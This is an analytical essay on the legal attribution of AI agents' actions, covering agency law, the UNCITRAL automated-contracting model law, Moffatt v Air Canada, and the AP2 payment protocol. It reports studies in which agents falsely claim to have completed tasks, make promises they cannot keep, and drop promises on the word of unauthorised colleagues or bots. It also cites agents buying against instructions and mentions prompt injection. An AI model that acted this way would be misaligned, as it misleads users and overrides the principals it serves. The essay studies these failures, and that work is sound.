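Most of these steps don't depend on the proxy's state of mind, since the principal does the authorizing and the audience does the accepting. The proxy's intentions matter when she takes on the role and when she speaks in it. Ludwig says her intentions and situation determine what her words mean, which makes her different from a tape recording. For example, Barack Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis once denied that Obama, or any White House official under him, had ordered surveillance of a US citizen. If Lewis had said "neither I nor any White House official under me", people would have taken "I" to mean Lewis.

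An AI agent can write that it accepts a role, but it hasn't accepted the role if it has no intentions. Garcia-Godinez (2026) argues in *Proxy Responsibility* that a proxy must be an autonomous agent, not an instrument, and must receive the power to act through an agreement with the principal. A dog can't be its owner's proxy, though the owner may have to pay for what it breaks. Garcia-Godinez considers the principal the author of what a proxy does within the powers she was given, while the dog's owner owns only the consequences.

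The comparison with a rubber stamp doesn't fit well either. Someone who stamps an invoice has decided about that invoice, or should have, and the stamp only records the decision. The finance team's agent sorts the invoices, and it may comment before anyone at the company has formed a view on any of them.

Ludwig's theory also leaves room for describing the agent as having no status role. He treats press releases and website postings as similar to a spokesperson, with authorized people behind the scenes. If a company adopts a general rule that an agent's "looks fine" counts as an approval, the company acts by adopting the rule, and the agent does not need to accept a role. This seems the most accurate description of AI agents whose outputs count as approvals.

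Ludwig's account is harder to apply when an agent chooses its own words, as spokespersons often do. Asked how better job opportunities could defeat the Islamic State group, the US State Department's Marie Harf began, "Well, I think there's a few stages here." Ludwig would say that the Obama administration asserted that it had a plan in stages, but didn't assert that Harf thought so. The principal is committed to the gist, but can disavow details more specific than he intended and anything the spokesperson had no authority to say. Similarly, an investor who lets someone with a power of attorney choose shares for him does buy those shares, but he doesn't intentionally buy those particular ones.

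Suppose a hotel tells its AI agent to settle complaints fairly, and the agent writes to a guest, "The lift company let you down, so I'm refunding two nights." The hotel can disown the remark about the lift company. It never intended a refund of two nights either, but it had left the size of the refund to the agent. If it could disavow every such choice, the agent could not settle anything. Ludwig recognizes that some proxies have authority to make policy and can commit a principal to things the principal did not specifically intend, and the refund seems to be such a case.

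Butlin and Viebahn see a problem with treating machines as proxies in such cases. According to Williams and Bayne, they distinguish a proxy who reads out a script, and so asserts nothing herself, from one who interprets the principal freely. The second makes her own assertions about what the principal believes, and listeners can blame her if she gets him wrong. The hotel's agent had no script and may be unable to make assertions of its own, so it may be neither kind of proxy. This is a good reason not to call it a spokesperson, but it does little to free the hotel from the refund, because that obligation rests on what the hotel arranged. Williams and Bayne also object that a general-purpose chatbot often has no obvious principal. Approvals rarely have this problem, because an organization has to set up the process in which they count. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises the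 further question of whether proxies can fill the gap in responsibility that chatbot speech leaves. That question belongs with the later discussion of who answers when no one decided.

### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

The guest can't see the hotel's instructions, so she can't tell what the hotel intended. Agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another, deals with this by distinguishing actual from apparent authority.

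An agent has actual authority when the principal has authorized it to act. Suppose a bakery instructs its AI agent to buy packaging for up to £2,000 an order, and the agent orders £1,400 worth of boxes. The bakery is bound because it authorized orders like this one. Gervais and Nay argue that a broad instruction, such as to negotiate the best available terms, also gives actual authority for terms that nobody foresaw. In their hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, two AI agents produced terms found in neither agent's instructions and sometimes invented budget limits. Lawyers often test actual authority by asking what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. An AI agent may not believe anything, so a court could instead ask what a reasonable reader would think the instructions allow.

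Apparent authority arises when the principal's words or conduct lead someone else to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Say the bakery writes to its suppliers that the agent "handles all our packaging orders" and doesn't mention the limit. If the agent then orders £5,000 worth of boxes from one supplier, it has exceeded its actual authority, but the bakery will probably have to pay, because its own letter misled that supplier.

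The agent's claims about itself can't create apparent authority. If they could, anyone could bind the bakery by claiming to act for it, and the bakery could do nothing to prevent this. Apparent authority makes the bakery pay because the bakery caused the supplier's mistake. AI agents add a further problem, because the other side may be able to get the agent to make the claim it wants. If a supplier asks the agent to confirm that it can spend £50,000 and the agent says yes, the supplier has very little evidence that the bakery authorized the spending.

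The distinction is not always clear, because a business communicates something to customers by putting a chatbot on its website. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany rejected the defence that a company's chatbot is a third party. That case concerned misleading statements to consumers, not authority to make contracts, but the company's decision to give customers the chatbot matters to both issues.

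A principal ratifies an unauthorized act by accepting it afterwards. Suppose the bakery's agent orders £900 worth of printed umbrellas from a supplier who knows the agent may buy only packaging. If the owner reads the order and starts selling the umbrellas, she has ratified the purchase, and the law generally treats it as if she had authorized it from the start. Ludwig similarly holds that a principal can endorse what a spokesperson said beyond her authority, and that the principal's silence may count as endorsement if he knew what she had said and had a chance to object. He adds that this doesn't mean the principal intended it all along. Knowledge matters in law too, so the managers in the finance team did not ratify the £18,000 payment if they knew nothing about it.

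On Ludwig's account, a proxy's words commit the principal only if the principal has authorized her and the audience knows about the arrangement. Legal doctrines separate these conditions. Under apparent authority, a principal can be bound by an act he didn't authorize, because the law also has to protect people who relied on the appearance of authority.

### Agents that are not persons

Gervais and Nay apply these doctrines to AI systems in general, which they call non-personal agents. The law can attribute such an agent's conduct to a human principal without treating the agent as a person. In their view, legal intent has always been a tool for deciding when acts have legal effect and who bears the blame or the risk, so courts don't need to find that an AI system has a mind. Giving an agent more discretion strengthens the case for binding the principal, who chose to delegate and usually knows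 more about the system than the other side does. American statutes on electronic contracts already attribute some automated acts to the businesses that use the software, as the next section explains.

They consider the objection that this in effect makes AI systems persons. They answer that attribution works one doctrine at a time, so an agent's conduct can count towards a contract without making the agent guilty of a crime. Attribution also leaves responsibility with the principal and gives the agent no right to own property or to sue. This is convincing, because the bakery owes the money for the boxes and its agent has gained no such rights.

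The word "agent" is a bigger problem for Gervais and Nay. Garcia-Godinez quotes a standard legal definition on which agency requires the agent to consent to act for the principal. He doesn't discuss Gervais and Nay, but his distinction between authorship and ownership suggests that if an AI agent can't consent, they have kept the results of agency law without the relationship that produced them. Their position is then closer to the rule for dogs, under which people are liable for the harm their animals do. Gervais and Nay respond that AI systems, unlike animals, are designed by people, so a system's conduct can be traced to somebody's choices. That is true of developers, but a bakery that rents an agent and writes it a paragraph of instructions has designed very little. Gervais and Nay also say that even developers often can't explain why a system did what it did.

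The objection matters little to the supplier, who wants to be paid whether the bakery is the author of the order or only responsible for its consequences. It matters more for approvals. The finance team's policy required a manager's approval so that someone other than the clerk would look at each invoice. Attributing the agent's comment to the company settles whose act it was, but it doesn't mean that anyone looked at the invoice. Two employees who check each other's work also both act for the company, but their checks are worth something because each can be asked for reasons. On her form, the auditor can therefore name the company as the payer, but she can name at most the agent as the one who checked the invoice.

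## When an agent's promise or contract binds the party using it

A contract usually forms when one party makes an offer and the other accepts it. An offer is a proposal definite enough that the other party can complete the deal by saying yes. In common-law countries such as England, each side must also give or promise something in return. A price on a supplier's website is normally an invitation to order, the customer's order is the offer, and the supplier's confirmation is the acceptance. The contract can form without anyone at the supplier considering that particular order, just as a vending machine can sell a drink without anyone approving the sale.

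AI agents fit into this scheme easily except when they do something nobody wanted. Suppose a hotel with 80 rooms needs 100 kettles. Its agent finds a supplier that sells them singly or in pallets of 100, at £12 a kettle either way, and enters 100 in the box for pallets. The supplier's software confirms the order a second later. The hotel meant to spend £1,200, but there is now a confirmed order for 10,000 kettles at a total of £120,000, and no one at either company has seen it.

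### The kettle order under the UNCITRAL Model Law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting is a text that states can copy into their own legislation. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted it in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide. The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene, so it applies to both the supplier's simple order software and the hotel's AI agent.

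Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract on the sole ground that no person reviewed what the system did, so the hotel can't escape the contract just by showing that nobody looked at the order. The hotel could still rely on other grounds. If the two companies had agreed that a manager must sign any order above £5,000, the missing signature would still matter. The drafters wrote of a system's "actions" and avoided the word "decision" because they did not want to imply that the system has a will of its own.

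Article 7 determines whose order it was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, they follow it. For example, they might both trade on a marketplace whose rules treat every order placed with the hotel's access key as the hotel's. Without such an agreement, the order belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's guide lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the action. Here they all point to the hotel. The software firm that rents out the agent is not the buyer, though the hotel may have a separate claim against it.

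Under article 7, the order for 10,000 kettles can still be attributed to the hotel even if the manager never wanted or expected it, and a court does not need to find out what she had in mind. Whether the hotel has to pay is a separate question that depends on other rules, such as the law of mistake and, in states that choose to include it, article 8.

Under article 8, the supplier may not rely on the order if the hotel could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the hotel did not expect it. A local supplier that has sold the hotel 100 kettles every few years should realize that 10,000 is a mistake, so it can't hold the hotel to the order. A national wholesaler that has never dealt with the hotel, and ships pallets to hotel chains every week, has no reason to suspect a mistake. It can insist on the £120,000 even though the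 manager did not expect the order, unless some other rule helps her. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated systems produce, and article 8 is a fairly narrow exception.

The hotel can also lose the exception through its own conduct. Suppose the agent had ordered towels by the pallet in March, and the hotel sent them back but changed nothing. By the time the agent ordered the kettles, the hotel could reasonably have expected another such order, so article 8 would not protect it even against the local supplier. That seems harsh, since the supplier would profit from a mistake it had noticed. But article 8 leaves the ordinary law of mistake in place, which may well lead to a different result.

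Article 8 only stops the supplier from relying on what the agent did, so it doesn't turn the order into one for 100 kettles either. According to the guide, a court can apply the article to particular terms as well as to a whole contract, so a judge might conceivably strike out the quantity and keep the rest. She would then have to find the right quantity somewhere else.

### Which rules are already in force

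UNCITRAL's table of states that have enacted its model laws has no column for automated contracting in the version issued on September 1 (UNCITRAL, 2026), so it records no enactments of the Model Law. Some state may have borrowed the text without being listed, but two years after its adoption, the Model Law seems to be mostly a proposal. States may still enact it through the influence of the Commonwealth, which adopted its own Model Law on Digital Trade in September 2025 to help members take up UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* in the legal magazine Slaw. Canada, however, has adopted none of UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce since the first, which dates from 1996.

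Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts an action or responds to electronic records without an individual reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or what terms resulted. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the official comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, which is treated as a tool. The drafters foresaw that programs might learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

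The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is worded more cautiously. It protects a contract that electronic agents helped to form, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Other law determines when an action is attributable to that person.

These American rules lead to about the same result for the hotel as articles 5 and 7, but they contain nothing like article 8. The uniform act lets an individual undo a mistake made in dealing with someone else's program if the program gave no chance to correct it and the individual reports it promptly, returns anything received and has not benefited from it. That would help a guest who types 11 nights instead of 1 on the hotel's booking page. With the kettles, the hotel's own program made the error, so the hotel would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

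### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The supplier's knowledge matters under article 8, and usually under the law of mistake too, but its software confirmed the order before any person there had seen it. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule for such cases. One suggestion was to infer a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which it used the system, but UNCITRAL left the question to judges.

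Singapore's Court of Appeal considered when a program's contract binds the party using it in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade there. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside prices, and its software began to close out the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money. Almost the only offers left were B2C2's. When there were too few orders to calculate a price, B2C2's program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The usual rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin instead of the usual 12 or so.

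Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on the exchange's terms, which made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades had never been valid, because the buyers were mistaken and B2C2 must have known it.

The court ruled four to one for B2C2 on this point. The programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the majority considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept 10 bitcoin and meant to take advantage of that, and concluded that he did not. They also thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered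 it obvious that such a trader would have seen a serious mistake.

On the majority's approach, a supplier can improve its legal position by taking people out of the process. A clerk who saw a small hotel order 10,000 kettles would suspect a mistake, but a programmer who wrote the order software five years ago has never heard of the hotel. Article 8 might avoid this result because it also covers what the supplier ought to have known, and a court could ask why the software had no check for an order a hundred times the usual size.

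The approach is harder still to apply if the supplier accepts orders with a language model. B2C2's programmer could explain in court why he had chosen the number 10. But nobody at the company that trained the supplier's model made any decisions about kettles, and the employee who wrote the model's instructions may not be able to predict how it will respond to an odd order. A court would probably have to ask what the supplier should have done before letting the model accept orders, which is closer to Lord Mance's question than to the majority's.

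### Agreeing on the risk in advance

Companies that trade regularly can settle much of this by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses drafted for the European Law Institute, whose governing bodies have not yet approved the May 2026 text. UNCITRAL told its secretariat at its summer session to work with the Institute on such terms, according to *Notes from UNCITRAL* (ICLRC, 2026), a report by observers from a legal research centre.

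The draft starts from the same rule as the Model Law's fallback, that whoever uses the system bears the legal effects of its actions. It makes an exception for an "unexpected outcome" and offers three definitions of that term. To see how they differ, suppose the hotel's contract with the supplier lets agents buy room equipment in orders of up to £150,000, and the hotel has set its own agent a limit of £5,000 an order. The limit failed because the agent calculated the total as 100 times £12.

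| Definition of an unexpected outcome | The order for 10,000 kettles |
|---|---|
| Option A: an action outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Expected, because £120,000 of room equipment is within the contract |
| Option B: an action the parties could not reasonably expect, given the kind of system and its purposes | Probably unexpected, at least if the supplier knows the hotel's size |
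| Option C: an action that departs from the parameters or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract | Unexpected, because it exceeds the hotel's £5,000 limit |

Option A is the easiest to apply, but it would hold the hotel to a very large order of kettles. Option C protects the hotel but disadvantages a supplier that can't see the £5,000 limit and may have shipped the goods in good faith. Article 8 would protect that supplier, because the hotel could escape the contract only if the supplier knew or should have known of the mistake. A supplier offered option C would be wise to ask for the hotel's limits in writing.

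The draft also has four versions of what happens when an outcome is unexpected. In the simplest, the hotel is not bound. Another lets the hotel object promptly that it couldn't reasonably have expected the order. Both companies then review the order and may agree to set it aside, which depends on the supplier's goodwill. A third version frees the hotel but requires it to give prompt notice, and also lets it keep the order, perhaps because the price of kettles has just gone up. This option resembles ratification, except that the parties have arranged for it beforehand. Under the last version, a hotel that fails to give prompt notice is bound.

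That last rule seems the most practical for large volumes of automated orders, because a supplier can treat silence as an answer. The version that lets the hotel keep the order also requires notice, but doesn't specify what happens if the hotel says nothing. The clauses bind only the companies that sign them, so a customer who has never agreed to one has to rely on the general law.

### Moffatt and the difference between a promise and a misstatement

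After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied in time, but did not receive the reduction.

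In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for a passenger against the airline. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal said this would make the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

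The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the information was misleading, that the airline had been careless about its accuracy, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or a total of $812.02 with interest and fees.

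The tribunal therefore held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's inaccurate description of the refund policy, not for breaking a promise the chatbot had made. Such a description is closer to the assertions discussed in the last section than to a commitment. Moffatt received about as much as the discount would have saved, so the distinction hardly mattered to the result, but it could matter in other cases. A business that has taken reasonable care over its chatbot's accuracy may have a defence to a claim of negligence. If the chatbot's words formed part of a contract, the business would usually be liable for breaking it even if it had taken care.

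Suppose the chatbot had instead written, "Book now and we will refund $650 of this fare." A passenger who booked would have a decent argument that this was an offer and that booking accepted it. The airline would then dispute the chatbot's authority to offer refunds, including whether putting it on the website gave it apparent authority. The tribunal in Moffatt's case did not have to decide that, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts.

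A newer American ruling also concerns attribution, but not contracts. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court held on the evidence before it that, under the main US law against computer hacking, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. This fits well with article 7, but it doesn't settle whether the user has to pay for what Comet buys.

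### Promises that no tool can keep

An agent's message can legally bind a company as soon as the agent sends it, but that doesn't ensure the company will do what the message promised. For example, a utility company's agent might tell a customer that a colleague will call her back tomorrow, without creating a ticket or telling any colleague. The company could easily make the call, but its staff wouldn't know that the agent had promised one.

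Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, measured how often agents promise to do something after the current exchange that nothing in their tools or software can carry out. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it can't send a reminder at nine the next morning. They gave models 293 requests, such as to remember an allergy or to report when a test run finishes, in five set-ups. One had no tools, one had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the other three each added one ability to the basic tools: scheduling, memory across conversations, or passing a case to human staff.

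The test covered four fairly small models with publicly available weights: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. With no tools and no information about what the software around them could do, they failed in 45.9% of responses. In 37.2% the model made an empty promise, and in 8.7% it falsely claimed to have already done something, such as setting a reminder. Adding a scheduler reduced the failure rate to 14.8%. Even then, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, the models did not call the scheduler for 7.6% of the promises that needed it. A company that gives its agent the right tool therefore makes the promise possible to keep, but does not ensure that the agent uses the tool.

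GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of responses without tools. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. The comparison is a little unfair because the same model also judged all the responses, including its own. Still, a gap this large suggests that empty promises are mainly a problem for businesses that run small, cheap models, at least for simple requests like these.

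The 45.9% figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues wrote about half of the requests from templates because they found almost no suitable ones in public chat logs. On requests adapted from real commands to voice assistants, the failure rate was 26.2%. Their automatic checker also raised false alarms, but they estimate that counting all of those as successes would still leave the 45.9% figure at 31.5% or more.

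They also tested three remedies. Telling the models what their software could and couldn't do cut failures to 25.0% when the models had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Stricter instructions, to call the right tool or else decline, cut failures by 40.6 percentage points without tools but by only 4.4 points with a scheduler, where they also made the models refuse more requests that they could have met. Checking each reply before the user saw it and having the model rewrite the bad ones worked best, cutting failures by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 points with a scheduler, with few extra refusals.

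Rewriting withdraws the promise before anyone relies on it. The customer who wanted a call gets an honest answer but still doesn't get the call. A company that wants to keep its promises would find it more useful for the software to create a ticket whenever a reply promises a call, but the researchers did not test that.

Tang and colleagues, following Searle's early work on speech acts, treat a promise as defective if the agent can't perform it. In contract law, by contrast, when a court attributes an agent's promise to phone a customer to the utility company using it, the court will consider whether the company could have made the call. The agent's lack of a telephone is no excuse. Many such promises would not be contracts, because the customer often gives nothing in return. But if she does, for example by agreeing to stay on a more expensive tariff until the call, the company may be bound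 by a promise that the agent itself could not keep.

### Who can cancel a promise

An obligation lasts until somebody performs it or it ends in some other way, and the person to whom it is owed can usually release the other party. An agent that serves several people therefore has to distinguish between those who can cancel a promise and those who merely want to. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*

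In their simulated workplace chat, Alice asks the assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Later somebody tells it not to bother. This may be Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot. After some unrelated messages, the agenda becomes final and the assistant either books the room or doesn't. The researchers ran 1,440 episodes with eight kinds of task on each of six models, and reported results for the 1,080 they had not used to develop the test. Under their rules, Alice, anyone she names and anyone the employer's policy authorizes can cancel the request. When there was no policy, they did not score a manager's cancellation as right or wrong, because it is unclear whether a manager may cancel a subordinate's request.

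The assistant can err by booking the room after Alice has cancelled, or by dropping the booking because someone with no say in the matter told it to. The table gives the results without a policy, as percentages of the relevant runs. The last column is a baseline, needed because a model that often forgets promises will also seem to obey the wrong people.

| Model | Acted after a valid cancellation | Dropped the promise after an invalid one, without asking Alice | Dropped it when nobody had cancelled |
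|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 61 | 64 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 | 58 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 64 | 31 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 | 28 | 17 |

Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation, with a message such as "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", and then booked the room a few turns later. It could give the right reply without keeping track of whether the promise still stood. The larger Qwen model almost never did this, but it accepted cancellations from the wrong people. When an ordinary colleague told it directly to drop the booking, it did so in 89% of runs, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. The table shows a lower figure for gpt-6.1-sol because the average includes hints and messages from bots, after which the model usually checked with Alice.

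Most models also let a bystander reinstate a cancelled promise. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then wrote that the assistant should go ahead after all, five of the six models went ahead in at least 67% of runs. The sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, did so in 8%.

A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel helped the larger models a lot. With it, gpt-6.1-sol handled 81% of episodes correctly, up from 50%, by a strict standard that includes telling Alice when someone else's valid cancellation takes effect. The policy helped Qwen3.5-9B much less, because a rule is of little use to a model that has lost track of what has happened. Qwen3.5-9B still acted after 62% of valid cancellations, and gpt-6-luna acted after them more often than it had without the policy.

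Some models did worse when given a note recording that the booking was owed to Alice, because the note still listed the promise as open after she had cancelled. With this note, Gemma's rate of acting after a valid cancellation rose from 53% to 74%. When the note also recorded the cancellation, the rate fell to 32%.

In a more realistic version, five of the models kept their own ledger of promises and updated it as messages came in. This nearly eliminated bookings after a valid cancellation in every model but Llama. Without the policy, though, the models recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs and then acted on those entries. A "released" entry is an institutional fact only if someone with the power to release the promise did so, but the models were recording whatever the last speaker wanted. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of episodes correctly,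 up from 49% with the policy alone. The other four improved by smaller amounts that could be due to chance.

The experiment is artificial in several ways. Wei and colleagues scripted the conversations and ran most episodes once. They also wrote the assistant's promise for it, so the results show how the models handle an existing promise, not whether they would have made one. The researchers measured what the assistant did, which can differ from what anyone owed. If a hotel's agent has sold a guest a late checkout, the manager can tell it not to honour the deal, and the agent may be right to obey her. But only the guest can release the hotel from its obligation. A ledger for a business would need separate entries for "we have decided not to do this" and "the customer has let us off", because in the first case the hotel may owe the guest money.

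## Payments: permission to spend and consent to a purchase

A customer asks her AI agent to buy running shoes and lets it spend up to $200 with her debit card. The agent buys a pair of hiking boots for $190. The shop sends the boots, and the bank takes the money from her account. The customer complains to the bank that she never authorized the payment, and the bank replies that she did.

They disagree partly because "authorized" can mean three things here. It can mean that the credential was valid, which it was, since the card was active and the customer had given the agent the card details herself. It can mean that the payment was within the spending limit, which it was, since $190 is under $200. It can also mean that the customer consented to this purchase, which she didn't, since she had asked for running shoes and the agent bought boots. The bank is right in the first two senses and the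 customer in the third. The agent was able to make the payment but didn't have permission to spend the money on boots.

When people shop for themselves, one click on "buy" usually approves the item, the price and the card together, because the page shows all three. With an agent, a customer may hand over her card in March, set a spending limit in April and ask for shoes in May, with different companies keeping the records. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

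In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel gives a starker example. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop accepts the order because the agent presents a valid access token, a piece of data that stands for a permission the user may have given weeks earlier. Only the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy.

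Consent can be harder to judge than in these two cases. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that plans a family holiday for $5,000. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The flights are plainly a mistake, but whether the family consented to the hotel depends on what they said about the beach, and perhaps on what they took for granted.

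### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The protocol is meant to give shops and payment companies evidence of what a customer approved. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's working group on payments.

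AP2 relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to produce a code for a particular text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of signed document, called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the customer is buying and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the payment companies. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the same order, so a thief can't use the payment mandate for the boots to pay for a television.

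If the customer is there to confirm the purchase, it goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a list of the items and prices.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved.
3. The screen shows the customer the order. If she agrees, she proves who she is, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen signs both mandates with her key.
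4. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and issues a token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks that the mandate matches the order it signed. The shop's payment processor checks the payment mandate, and both return signed receipts.

The customer would see the boots at step 3 and could refuse them. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, also asks the user to approve every purchase, according to Wagman. She expects this safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval each time is only "a faster checkout button".

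AP2 uses two sets of mandates for purchases made while the customer is away. Before she leaves, she approves "open" mandates on the trusted surface. These set limits, such as acceptable items, shops and amounts, and include the agent's key so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds an order that seems to fit, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its key and submits both sets. The shop checks the order against the limits on items, and the credential provider checks the payment against the limits on amount and payee. The agent's signature counts as approval of the order only because the customer authorized it in advance through the open mandates.

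AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of gold trainers for $199, under a cap of $200. The open mandates expire after an hour, since AP2 advises that they last only as long as the task requires. If the shop can't tell whether an order meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the customer back to confirm the order herself.

What happens to the boots therefore depends on what the customer signed before she left.

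| Limits in the open mandates | Result |
|---|---|
| Any item from this shop, up to $200 | The purchase goes through |
| One of three listed running shoes, up to $200 | The shop has to refuse the order |
| One of four listed items, up to $200, where the agent has put the boots on the list | The purchase goes through |

The protocol in the second row is a real achievement because it turns the customer's consent into something a shop can check. But limits on items are optional, and the shop checks them by product number. In the third row, the agent made its mistake while drafting the list. The customer approved four product names without noticing that one was a pair of boots, so the boots will pass every later check.

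A $200 cap doesn't necessarily limit total spending to $200 either, because a second pair of boots at $190 would also be under the cap. AP2 forbids the agent to use the same open mandate for overlapping purchases, but it permits, rather than requires, payment companies to reject the second one.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. The signed documents will show if the shop charges $230 for boots it had listed at $190, or if the agent buys from a shop outside the list.

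The mandates can't show that the agent understood the customer, because none of the fields AP2 defines for them holds her original request. In the third row, the mandates, the order and the parcel therefore all agree. One suggestion in AP2 is that a card network could settle a dispute by comparing the complaint with the signed checkout mandate, which would favour the shop. To show that she had asked for running shoes, the customer would need the conversation, which the agent's provider holds. Luitel proposes that the provider preserve the original request and have the user approve its translation into limits. An investigator could then at least find where the mistake happened.

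Wagman adds that a signature can't prove that the agent acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. She would like mandates to include priorities and conditions, such as never buying anything nonrefundable without asking. Sellers could easily check that condition, since they know which fares are refundable. But the agent would first have to turn a preference for a hotel "near the beach" into a distance, and it could get that wrong too.

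A signature's value as evidence also depends on whose key made it. AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign instead of the customer, after the provider's own screen has collected her consent. The sample mandates for the gold trainers carry a provider's key. Such a signature proves that the provider vouches for her consent. This is good evidence that the buyer wasn't a stranger with a stolen card, but weaker evidence in a dispute about whether that provider's agent misread her.

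The protocol's designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message hijacks a model, and they tell implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. They aim to limit the damage, so that a customer can lose $200 rather than her savings. But AP2 leaves the question of who bears the $190 loss to the card networks and the law.

### Regulation E and the person who was given the card

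Regulation E is the US federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It limits a consumer's losses from unauthorized transfers, for example to $50 if she reports a stolen card within two business days. A transfer from a consumer's account is unauthorized if someone else initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom she "furnished" the means of access, such as a card and its PIN, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

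Suppose a woman lends her nephew her card to buy running shoes, and he buys himself a games console. He had no authority to do that and she gets nothing from it, but the bank doesn't have to refund her. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, a consumer is fully liable when someone she trusted with access exceeds the authority she gave. The rule presumably exists because the bank sees the card and the PIN, but not what the aunt told her nephew.

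Banks can argue that an AI agent is in the nephew's position. The customer chose it, gave it access and can tell the bank to stop its payments, and the bank knew nothing about running shoes. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* explains the banks' view by similarly comparing the agent to someone you give a credit card to make a purchase.

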